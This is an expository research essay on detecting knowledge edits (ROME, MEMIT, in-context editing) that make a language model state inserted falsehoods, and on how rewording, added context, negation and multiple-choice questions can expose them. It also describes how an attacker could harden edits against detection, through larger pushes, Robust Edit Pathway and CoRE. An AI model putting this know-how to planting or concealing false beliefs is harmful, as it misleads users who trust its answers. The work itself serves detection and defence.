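# Detecting edited knowledge in a language model from its text outputs alone

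## Knowledge edits and what an outside tester can see

A knowledge edit is a deliberate change to a language model, made after training, that causes it to give a new answer about a particular fact. Developers use edits to correct errors and outdated information without the cost of retraining the model. Anyone who can alter a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can use the same techniques to make it state a falsehood of their choice.

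In the standard example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made one small change to the weights of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They gave the altered model the start of a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, and it continued with a train to Rome and a journey time of 5 hours and 50 minutes. It completed a sentence about what is right across from the tower with the Vatican, and added the Colosseum a few blocks away and a street cart selling gelato. Neither prompt mentioned Rome or resembled the statement the researchers used to make the change.

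A user of this model would see fluent, specific prose with no sign that somebody had inserted the tower's location. General exams also show little. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) inserted misinformation into Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the model's score on a set of yes/no questions fell from 62.2 to 61.1. A user who knows where the tower stands would notice the error, but could not tell from a single wrong answer whether somebody had inserted it, because language models also make plenty of factual errors without being edited.

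Youssef and colleagues (2024) point out in *Has this Fact been Edited?* that malicious edits can spread through public repositories such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where anyone can upload an altered model with one line of code and no validation. People who download the model can inspect its weights, but those who use it through a chat window can only send prompts and read answers. How much of an edit they could find that way is an open question.

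### Facts and the ways to change them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). A prompt p(s, r) expresses the subject and the relation and leaves the object for the model to supply. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the continuation y after the prompt x, and P′ the same probability after the edit. Then, for a fact that the model knew and an edit that worked:

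- before the edit, the y that maximises P(y | p(s, r)) is o, the original answer;
- after the edit, the y that maximises P′(y | p(s, r)) is o′, the inserted answer.

Locate-and-edit methods directly alter the few weight matrices that researchers think store the fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, treats one matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table, where a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector of learned properties (the value). ROME computes a key k for the Eiffel Tower and a value v that makes the model answer Rome, then chooses a new matrix W′ such that W′k = v, changing the table's other entries as little as possible. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, writes thousands of facts at once.

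Learned editors use a second network to compute the edit. MEND trains a small network that takes the gradient for the desired answer (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) and returns a change to the weights. Many such changes can cancel each other when combined, so MALMEN solves a least-squares problem to find a single change that works for all the edits.

Fine-tuning continues training on statements of the new fact. It takes more computing and data preparation than the specialised editors and can damage other knowledge, so Youssef and colleagues left it out of their detection experiments. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) does include FT-M, a restricted version that trains a single layer and computes the training error only on the answer.

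Synthetic document fine-tuning also continues training, but on many generated documents that treat the claim as true, such as guidebooks that direct the tower's visitors to Rome or histories of Roman ironwork that mention the tower in passing. The model therefore trains on the claim in many wordings and contexts, much as it would have with a real fact.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) leaves the weights unchanged and instead places the new claim, with demonstrations of how to use it, in the text that the model reads before the user's question. This works on closed models too; Mao and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the inserted answer for 93% of individual facts under IKE. Youssef and colleagues exclude methods that add something to a model without changing its weights, because removing the addition undoes the edit. That is a fair reason for someone who has the model, but it does not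 help a tester who sees only its outputs and may have no way of knowing whether a false answer comes from altered weights or hidden instructions.

### Scoring an edit, and scoring a detector

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) lists four measures researchers commonly apply to an edit. The table illustrates each with an example about the Eiffel Tower.

| Measure | What it asks | Example |
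|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the model give the inserted answer to the prompt that served to make the edit? | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" should yield Rome |
| Generalisation | Does it do so for paraphrases? | "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" should yield Rome |
| Locality (or specificity) | Do unrelated facts keep their old answers? | "Louvre Museum is located in the city of" should still yield Paris |
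| Portability | Do facts that follow from the edit change with it? | A question about lunch near the tower should yield restaurants in Rome |

Efficacy alone is weak evidence that the model has taken up the new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the published version of the ROME work, also reports an edit to a late stage of the model's attention mechanism, the part that carries information between words. This edit had fair efficacy and specificity but did not generalise at all, which means the model had only learned to repeat a sentence.

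Definitions vary between papers, so scores are not always comparable. Mao and colleagues include paraphrases in a single "edit success" rate and measure portability on neighbouring prompts, such as those that use another name for the same subject. By their measures, ROME reached 99.1% edit success on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but only 58.4% portability and 41.7% locality, meaning that the edits changed the answers to more than half of the unrelated facts used as a check. Yet the exam score barely changed, most likely because a broad exam rarely tests what an edit damages.

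A tester relies on these shortfalls to detect an edit. If an edit scored perfectly on all four measures, its only trace in the text would be a consistent false answer.

Detectors need scores of their own. Suppose a tester checks 100 candidate facts, meaning facts that the tester suspects and chooses to check, and that somebody has edited 10 of them. The test raises 12 alarms, and 8 are right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 8/12 or 67%. Recall, the share of edits found, is 8/10 or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

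F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 facts would give perfect recall, 10% precision and an F1 of 18%. As a sanity check, Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier on a model that contained no edits, and it scored between 46% and 50%, about as well as random guessing. Precision also falls as edits become rarer among the facts that a tester checks, so an F1 score from a test set in which half the facts are edited overstates how well a detector would work on a real model.

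### Levels of access

Text-only access is the most limited kind, in which a tester can only send prompts and read the generated text. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), usually for the top few candidates at each position. A tester who can run the model can also read its hidden states, or activations, which are the vectors it computes at each layer and token. White-box access means access to both the weights and the hidden states. It also includes the generated text and log probabilities, since a tester with the weights can compute them.

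Several detectors depend on log probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. In a 2025 conference paper, Li and colleagues listed what the main interfaces returned: log probabilities for the top 20 candidates from OpenAI and DeepSeek, the top 8 from Grok, an unspecified number from Gemini, and none from Claude.

Whether OpenAI provides log probabilities now depends on the model. Its API reference, *Create a model response*, still describes an option to include them with each answer. But *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove all requests for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Documented options also don't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported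 that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token but produced server errors when asked for two or more candidates. One user later found that the fault was gone for GPT-5.4.

Claude still does not appear to return log-probabilities. Anthropic lets developers call its models with software written for OpenAI's interface, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability fields as "ignored". A tester of Claude or GPT-6 Astra therefore has only the text to work from.

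Youssef and colleagues mention a partial workaround, which is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. If the model answers Rome with probability q, the share of Rome in n independent samples has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), so 100 samples at q = 0.5 give a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is slow for a long list of candidate facts and nearly useless for answers with a probability of one in a thousand, which log probabilities might reveal at once. When reasoning is switched on, a tester also cannot control how random the GPT-6 models' sampling is, so the counts reflect whatever settings OpenAI has chosen.

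### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Youssef and colleagues framed detection as a choice between two labels. The tester must supply a candidate fact and a prompt that retrieves it from a model containing edits. The detector then decides whether the model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit.

Youssef and colleagues list whether a model has been edited at all as a separate question for future work, and it is much harder to answer from outside. One confirmed edit shows that the model was edited, but a tester cannot rule out editing by checking candidate facts, however many turn out clean. If someone had changed only the location of a bridge in Portugal, a tester who checked a thousand facts about medicine would miss it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real testers cannot tell in advance whether a model contains edits, and they start from an edited model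 for convenience.

*Does this model differ from its reference?* A reference model is a trusted copy of the unaltered model, or a store of its outputs. Li and colleagues remark that the comparison is trivial for a tester who has both sets of weights. A tester who can only query the model through an interface needs statistical tests. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the boundary of a model's knowledge to detect when a provider has swapped one model for another. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the single-letter prompt "x" was enough to detect many changes to a model. Such a prompt cannot show which fact has changed, or whether any has, since a provider may also have updated the model for ordinary reasons. If somebody edited the model before the tester stored the reference outputs, the reference will contain the same edit and the comparison will not reveal it.

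Even a firm yes to any of these questions does not establish whether the change was malicious, since many edits are corrections. Li and colleagues built classifiers to separate factual updates from misinformation, bias, offensive content and harmful advice.

### Where the length idea comes from

The proposal to detect edits by varying prompt length comes from one sentence in the limitations section of a paper by Youssef and colleagues, published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their classifiers need hidden states or token probabilities, and closed models may supply neither. They planned instead to separate edited from unedited knowledge by how behaviour shifts on "prompts with similar semantics but in different lengths". They specify no lengths, no way to score the shift and no threshold for flagging an edit. They presumably hope that the model will still give a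 fact it learned from thousands of texts when the question is longer and more roundabout, but will sometimes give the original answer in place of an inserted one.

They credit Rosati and colleagues with the inspiration, but that study only partly supports the idea. Rosati and colleagues asked edited models to write articles, such as one about the Eiffel Tower that had to cover its city, country and architect, and found that results on the usual short tests did little to predict the quality of the long texts. The task, the prompt and the length of the answer all differed from those of a short test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length. The researchers also knew which facts they had edited and were measuring how well the edits held, not trying to detect them.

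Nobody appears to have published a trial of the length test as of December 2026. In the closest later work, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for a string of tokens that restores an edited model's original answers when a user places it before the question. The best string did so for 49% of edited facts. Anyone with a text box can use it, but finding it required access to the model's gradients and a training set of facts with known original and inserted answers. The researchers also varied the length of a related prefix made of optimised vectors, which users cannot type. Recovery did not rise steadily with length. On Llama 3, it reached 85% with 8 vectors but fell to 58% with 64. Learned prefixes also improved factual recall in unedited models, by an average of 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting, so a changed answer under such a prefix is not by itself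 a sign of an edit.

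## Why an edited fact changes with the wording of the question

The length test assumes that an edited model gives the inserted answer for some wordings of a question but not for others. ROME's weight-update formula gives a reason to expect this.

### How ROME writes a fact into a matrix

Today's language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token of the text. Each layer updates these vectors by adding the outputs of its attention mechanism and its feed-forward block. Unlike attention, the feed-forward block works on one token at a time.

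Meng and colleagues looked for where a fact enters this process. They gave 1,000 factual statements to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer. They then restored one clean vector at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt worked, as expected, but so did restoring vectors at the last token of the subject, mostly because of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that these blocks recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the next word.

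A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into the key k. The second, W, turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. ROME changes only W, in three steps:

1. It places the subject after 50 short random openings, reads the key at the subject's last token each time, and averages the results to get k∗.
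2. It searches for a value v∗ that makes the model give the inserted answer when v∗ replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Here C is the uncentred covariance of the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula includes it to keep the disturbance to other stored facts small.

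### The fraction of the edit that another wording receives

A user's question will rarely produce exactly k∗. Multiplying W′ by some other key k gives

W′k = Wk + a(v∗ − Wk∗), where a = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the full change that the edit makes to the block's output, and a is the fraction of that change that this wording receives. If k equals k∗, a = 1 and the block outputs v∗. If the two keys have nothing in common after C⁻¹ has discounted the directions that many keys share, a = 0 and the block's output does not change. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) study the opposite problem, edits that disturb other facts. They arrive at a similar coefficient and show that an edit leaves other facts completely undisturbed only if the coefficient is zero for their keys.

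Suppose, for example, that the unedited model scores Paris 3 logits higher than Rome (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), and that the full edit moves the gap by 8 logits in Rome's favour. If the effect on the scores is proportional to a, Rome leads by 8a − 3 logits.

| Fraction a | Rome's lead in logits | Share of sampled answers that are Rome, if only the two cities compete |
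|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.375 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 0 | −3 | 5% |

A tester who sees only the most probable answer would notice no change until *a* fell below 0.375, when the edit has lost more than 60% of its strength. Repeated sampling would show the decline sooner, since about a quarter of the answers are already "Paris" at *a* = 0.5.

The tipping point depends on how strongly the model favored the original answer before the edit. If the original answer led by L logits before the edit and the inserted answer leads by m after it, the two tie when a reworded question triggers a fraction a = L/(L + m) of the edit's effect. With m fixed at 5, doubling L from 3 to 6 raises the tipping point from 0.375 to 0.55, so a well-established fact should resurface under milder changes of wording.

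An attacker could compensate by pushing harder. A push of 30 logits would let Rome win down to a = 0.1, but it would also add more than 3 logits for Rome to any other subject whose key has a fraction above 0.1. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this conflict as two limits on similarity to k∗, which must be high enough for every wording of the edited fact and low enough for everything else. They found that Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, often breaks the second limit. For instance, its key for Michael Jordan closely resembles its key for "Kobe" at the end of a passage about career assists.

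The example is much simpler than a real model, in which the pushed vector passes through many more layers, those layers are not linear, and the old output Wk also varies with the wording. Yan and colleagues make a similar simplification in their proofs, where the edited block reaches the output through a single attention layer.

### Which rewordings change the key

In these models a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so words after the subject don't change the key. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower, which millions of people visit every year, is in the city of" produce the same key at "Tower" and so the same a. The extra words can only make a difference later, when attention carries the value to the end of the prompt. Text before the subject does change the key, and so does using another name for the subject. This matters when designing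 a length test, because long clauses before and after the name act on different parts of the mechanism.

Some questions do not produce the key that the edit relies on. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, because the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Changing both takes two edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore still answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for a famous iron tower in Paris.

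Yan and colleagues measured how much rewording matters. They used CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. They chose facts that the model already knew and inserted the false answers one at a time. They counted an edit as a success if the inserted answer was the model's most probable one. They then altered the prompts for 400 test facts in three ways: they replaced the subject's name with another name supplied by GPT-4o mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"; shuffled the tokens of the name; or added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The table gives ROME's success rates in percent.

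| Edited model | Original prompt | Renamed subject | Shuffled name | Long unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |

The paper describes the Llama 2 results as drops of 39%, 87% and 10.2%. These are percentage-point differences, but they are also relative drops because ROME started at 100.0. The two measures differ on ZsRE, a second benchmark, where adding long text cut ROME's success on Llama 2 from 92.1 to 68.2, a loss of 23.9 points or 26%. The effect of unrelated text evidently depends a lot on the set of facts. The 87% drop is the least useful of the three for a tester, because no user would type "ia Sloven" and it is not obvious that a model should treat it as Slovenia.

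The keys changed roughly as the formula requires. Yan and colleagues' similarity measure estimates a, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Renaming or shuffling the subject generally brought the score below 0.4, sometimes as low as for a random key, while long unrelated text left it between 0.2 and 0.9. If a is usually below 0.4 for a renamed subject but 61% of those prompts still produce the inserted answer, then many edits must be at least two and a half times as strong as the original prompt requires. Consistent with this, the researchers found that values in the edited layer were much larger after an edit than before. The tipping point of 0.375 in the worked example is therefore probably too high for a typical ROME edit, and a tester should expect many rewordings to leave the inserted answer in place.

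ROME's limited robustness to rewording comes largely from its choice of key. When Deng, Wei and colleagues took the key from the last token of the whole question instead of the last token of the subject (*Everything Is Editable*, 2024), ROME's accuracy on paraphrased questions fell from 68.4% to 23.6%, and MEMIT's from 64.3% to 27.1%. Part of this loss came from weaker edits overall, since accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 77.9% to 44.1% for ROME. Averaging the key over random openings matters less. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli used the key from the prompt alone and got edits in GPT-J that were slightly more reliable but generalised slightly worse. ROME's original code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys in the same formula. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as a main reason why a single edit occasionally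 wrecks the whole model, which any user would notice at once.

An attacker can also repair the weakness. Yan and colleagues built an add-on called Robust Edit Pathway, placed just after the key. A small network learns to move the keys for other names and contexts towards k∗, and a gate switches it on only for tokens that seem to concern the edited subject. With the add-on, ROME's success on renamed subjects in Llama 2 rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for names the network had trained on, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for names it had not. The share of related facts that kept their answers fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. The repair is partial and needs extra training for each edit, but it would remove much of the tester's signal, and the added component would be visible only to someone with the model's files.

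### What the model answers when an edit fails

The worked example has only two possible answers, so a failed edit always brings Paris back, but a real model can give other answers. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) counted how often the inserted answer and the original answer each appeared in the output of an edited Llama 2 7B chat model. They used facts from CounterFact and three kinds of prompt: the direct prompt, an equivalent one from the benchmark, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence that a language model had written to express the fact less directly. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the inserted answer and, in brackets, the percentage with the original answer.

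| Editing method | Direct prompt | Equivalent prompt | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 | 74.7 (2.2) | 66.7 (8.1) |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 78.2 (2.0) | 73.4 (5.5) |
| MEND | 55.6 | 9.6 (26.5) | 2.5 (45.3) |
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.0 (1.3) | 97.8 (16.8) |

With ROME, the inserted answer was missing from about a quarter of the responses to equivalent prompts, but the original answer appeared in only 2.2% of them. Most failures gave neither answer. A tester who looks only for the original answer would miss these cases, so a shift score (a measure of how much the answers change between short and long prompts) should count any change of answer.

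One likely reason for the low figure is that the model had no firm original answer to go back to. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B chat completed only 31.8% of CounterFact's direct prompts correctly, or 57.0% when the researchers added an instruction and worked examples. Many of the benchmark's subjects are obscure, with Wikipedia pages that get between 100 and 1,000 views a month, whereas ordinary question-answering datasets contain more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. When Ma and colleagues sorted the facts by popularity, edits to popular facts still worked on direct prompts but failed more often on rephrased prompts. For the most viewed subjects, ROME's success on rephrased prompts was about 14% below its average. This agrees with the formula, in which a larger original lead raises the tipping point. It is mildly encouraging for a tester, because an attacker who wants to mislead many people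 would probably choose a fact that many people ask about.

Replacing the subject's name with a pronoun weakened the edit more than the rewordings in the table did. Both versions of the prompt followed a passage about the subject, so that the pronoun referred to something. After a ROME edit, the model gave the inserted answer to 55.7% of direct prompts that repeated the name and 21.3% of those that used a pronoun. The original answer appeared in 34.9% of the responses to the pronoun version.

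Conversation can also bring back the original answer. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful MEMIT edits and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each fact through related topics without revealing the inserted answer. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the inserted answer, then denied it and returned to the original. In another 22%, it retracted the inserted answer but did not settle on either one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, Stephen King's novel. The model's answers became inconsistent once the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, which it still recalled correctly. The sample is small, and a conversation changes topic, length and wording all at once, so the 38% does not estimate how often a single rephrased question would bring back the original answer.

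The researchers also had a user openly doubt the inserted answer. ROME's success then fell to 16.9%, and the original answer appeared 40.7% of the time. This is hard to use as evidence of editing because one of the two doubting prompts suggested the original answer, and chat models often change their answers when a user objects.

### Why the original answer survives

Ma and colleagues inferred from these reversals that the original answers are "not erased but suppressed". The formula is consistent with this, because W′k is the old output Wk plus the edit. ROME also changes only one matrix in one layer, so the other layers still contribute whatever they did before to the answer Paris.

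Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing the facts involved. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some entries of an edited matrix and deletes the others. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, deleted few entries and otherwise kept the model's behaviour close to that of the unedited model. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits across ten types of relation, then applied it to 1,700 other edits. With 10% to 15% of the matrix deleted, the original answer was again more probable than the inserted one in 82% of these cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for Llama 3.2 3B and 68% for Qwen2.5 7B. For MEMIT edits, the figure was between 70% and 78% on the same three models.

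A mask cannot contain answers to questions it never trained on, so the original answers must still exist elsewhere in the model. This is not very surprising, because the editing method changes so little. *One Mask to Rule Them All* attributes the model's use of the inserted answer to attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers then copies far too much of it to the end of the prompt. Later feed-forward blocks behave much as they did before the edit. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's output grows only modestly, but attention shows the same surge in later layers, 19 to 21. The mask removes this surge in both models. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that most edits cannot work without the weights the mask deletes.

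So an edited model contains both answers, and later attention layers largely determine which one it outputs. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied the opposite case in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where an edited model returns to its original answer. They transferred internal vectors from a prompt that caused reversion into one that did not. Under the first prompt, the inserted answer was weaker from the start at the subject's last token, as a smaller a would predict. The original answer was no stronger there, but it came in later, when particular attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copied information about it to the end of the prompt. Their prompts caused reversion by mentioning the original answer beforehand, but Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, also found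 that added context can stop a model from giving the inserted answer.

### Edits that follow the name and ignore the rest of the sentence

If an edit ties an answer to a subject's name, we would expect the model to sometimes give that answer even when the question calls for a different one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding "not" to prompts. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with English, but not when the sentence ends in "is not". The study made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, all descended from ROME's approach. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of CounterFact, MEMIT produced the inserted answer for 98.2% of plain prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. When the edits themselves used negated sentences, such as one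 saying that Darrieux's mother language is not English, the model still gave the negated answer to 81.5% of plain prompts.

They conclude that current methods exploit shortcuts and do not teach a model the meaning of a fact, but the results are more mixed. On another dataset, WikiCounterfact, MEMIT produced the inserted answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of plain ones. Unedited language models also mishandle negation, so a tester would need to know how often an unedited model completes "is not" with its usual answer before drawing strong conclusions from the 6.2% figure.

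Their second experiment is easier to turn into a test. They joined each prompt to its inserted answer and prompted the model to label the resulting statement true or false. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct produced the inserted answer 93.4% of the time but labeled the same claim true only 37.3% of the time. Such a mismatch between completing a sentence and answering a direct question is odd, and text-only access is enough to see it.

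Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar gap with multiple-choice questions that offered both the original and the inserted answer. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct with each of three recent methods. In this experiment, the edits replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model produced or chose the inserted answer.

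| Model | Generates the inserted answer | Chooses it in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit taught the model to produce the new answers but barely changed which answer it chose when shown both the old and new ones. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that matter little for other knowledge, did not show this gap, but the model's scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as the number of edits grew. A multiple-choice question would therefore have exposed many edits made with RLEdit and UltraEdit but few made with AlphaEdit. To write such a question, the tester must guess the original answer, and seeing that answer may itself make the model more likely to choose it.

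### Newer models and other kinds of edit

The evidence for ROME's stability came from old models and lenient scoring. Meng and colleagues reported success on 96.4% of paraphrases for GPT-2 XL and 99.1% for GPT-J, a 2021 model, but they counted a success whenever the inserted answer was more probable than the original, so a model that answered with a third city could pass. The later studies, which mostly check the model's actual answer, find much larger failures, including in newer models. Renamed subjects caused similar losses in Llama 2 and in Qwen2, released a year later, and the negation and multiple-choice results come from 2024 models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Greater size did not help in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where ROME's success on equivalent prompts was 74.7% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 73.0% on the 13-billion one.

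There is less evidence for the attention explanation. *One Mask to Rule Them All* traces the surge only in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, and it begins in a different place in each. None of these studies edited a model with more than 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the systems most people now use. The formula for *a* applies to a matrix of any size, but these experiments don't show what values *a* would take in a much larger model.

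The choice of editing method probably matters more than the age of the model. In tests by Ma and colleagues, MEND's edits were much more fragile than ROME's, even though MEND does not write a single key as ROME does. IKE, which works through the prompt, gave the inserted answer to 98% of equivalent prompts, so rewording the question would do little to reveal a false claim in hidden instructions. I see no reason to expect edits made by synthetic document fine-tuning to depend on one key as ROME's do.

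## Why longer prompts and longer answers expose an edit

Suppose someone has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A tester could lengthen the question, the text before it, or the answer.

| What gets longer | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | "If a visitor wanted to climb the Eiffel Tower, the iron structure that Gustave Eiffel's company finished in 1889, which city would she have to travel to?" |
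| The text before the question | A paragraph about the history of ironwork, followed by "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" |
| The answer | "Write an article about the Eiffel Tower. Include its city, country and architect." |

The proposal by Youssef and colleagues most naturally refers to wordier questions, but these have the least evidence that they expose an edit. In the closest experiment, Ma and colleagues tested ROME on fill-in-the-blank sentences, and it did somewhat worse than on the benchmark's own equivalent prompts. But those sentences were also less direct, and the blank could fall anywhere in them, so length alone may not explain the difference. Researchers have done much more work on adding text before the question and on longer answers.

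### Text before the question

Ma and colleagues also put the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the original answer removed, before the direct prompt. In Llama 2 7B chat, this cut ROME's success from 99.9% to 55.7%, and MEMIT's from 99.9% to 81.2%. They then added the profile of a random other subject at the front, which made the prompt longer without adding anything relevant. ROME's success fell by only another 4 points, to 51.7%, and MEMIT's by about 1 point. Similarly, the 512 tokens of unrelated text that Yan and colleagues added lowered ROME's score by only about 10 points on Llama 2. The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

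The passages also changed how edits failed. After a passage about the subject, the original answer appeared in 26.3% of ROME's outputs, compared with 2.2% when Ma and colleagues only reworded the prompt. Context therefore seems much better than rewording at bringing back the original answer, even when the context does not contain it. Combining a passage with a fill-in-the-blank question weakened the edit further. The inserted answer then appeared in 24.7% of ROME's outputs and the original in 24.8%.

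*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* compares different kinds of context more directly, using a new benchmark called CHED that places one sentence of at most 20 words before the prompt. For each of 21,782 facts from CounterFact, the researchers looked up entities that Wikidata, a public database of facts, links to the subject, the original answer or the inserted answer. They favoured rare, closely connected words and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence containing each. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the words include Magic Johnson (linked to Jordan), FIBA (linked to basketball) and football (linked to soccer). Other sentences contain the subject itself or one of the two answers.

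Scoring needs only the model's text output. The model writes up to 50 tokens, and an edit counts as successful if the inserted answer appears and the original answer does not. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 1,000 edits. CoRE is the researchers' own editing method.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
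| Contains the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Contains the original answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Contains the inserted answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Contains a word linked to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Contains a word linked to the original answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Contains a word linked to the inserted answer | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

Mentioning the original answer in the prompt roughly halved MEMIT's success. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since a model that has just read about basketball may repeat the word while still calling Jordan a soccer player, and this counts as a failure. This problem is less likely when the prompt contains only a word linked to the original answer, but MEMIT's success still fell by 18 points in that case.

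When the sentence before the prompt contained the false answer, even an unedited Llama 3 gave that answer, without mentioning the true one, 40.1% of the time. A tester who suspects that a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should therefore keep the word "Rome" out of the added text.

Two further experiments suggest that length has little to do with these drops. In the first, the researchers replaced each sentence with its linked word alone, such as "FIBA". For words linked to the original answer, MEMIT succeeded 73.2% of the time after the bare word and 72.7% after the full sentence. In the second, they compared CHED's sentences with random ones, this time checking only the first 10 tokens of the output. When the sentence was sent as a user message, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time after sentences with a word linked to the original answer and 87.4% after random sentences.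 Without chat formatting, the gap was smaller, 86.5% against 92.4%. The researchers speculate that training on users' preferences makes models pay more attention to what users write. If so, this would help a tester with text-only access, whose prompts usually reach the model as user messages.

CoRE (Context Robust Editing) makes edits less sensitive to context. When MEMIT searches for the value v∗ that produces the inserted answer, it tries the prompt after a few bland openings that begin with words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE instead builds the openings from the subject, the original answer and the inserted answer, and adds a penalty to the search:

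penalty = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

Here h_i^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ when the prompt follows opening i, L is the number of layers in the sum, D is the number of entries in each hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when different openings lead to different hidden states, so the search favours a value that works similarly after any opening. With CoRE, a word linked to the original answer lowered the score by 9 points, compared with 18 with MEMIT. *SUIT* (2025) reports that its later editing method also did better on CHED than the methods it was compared with. If an attacker used either method, a tester would find less evidence of the edit.

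### How context brings the original answer back

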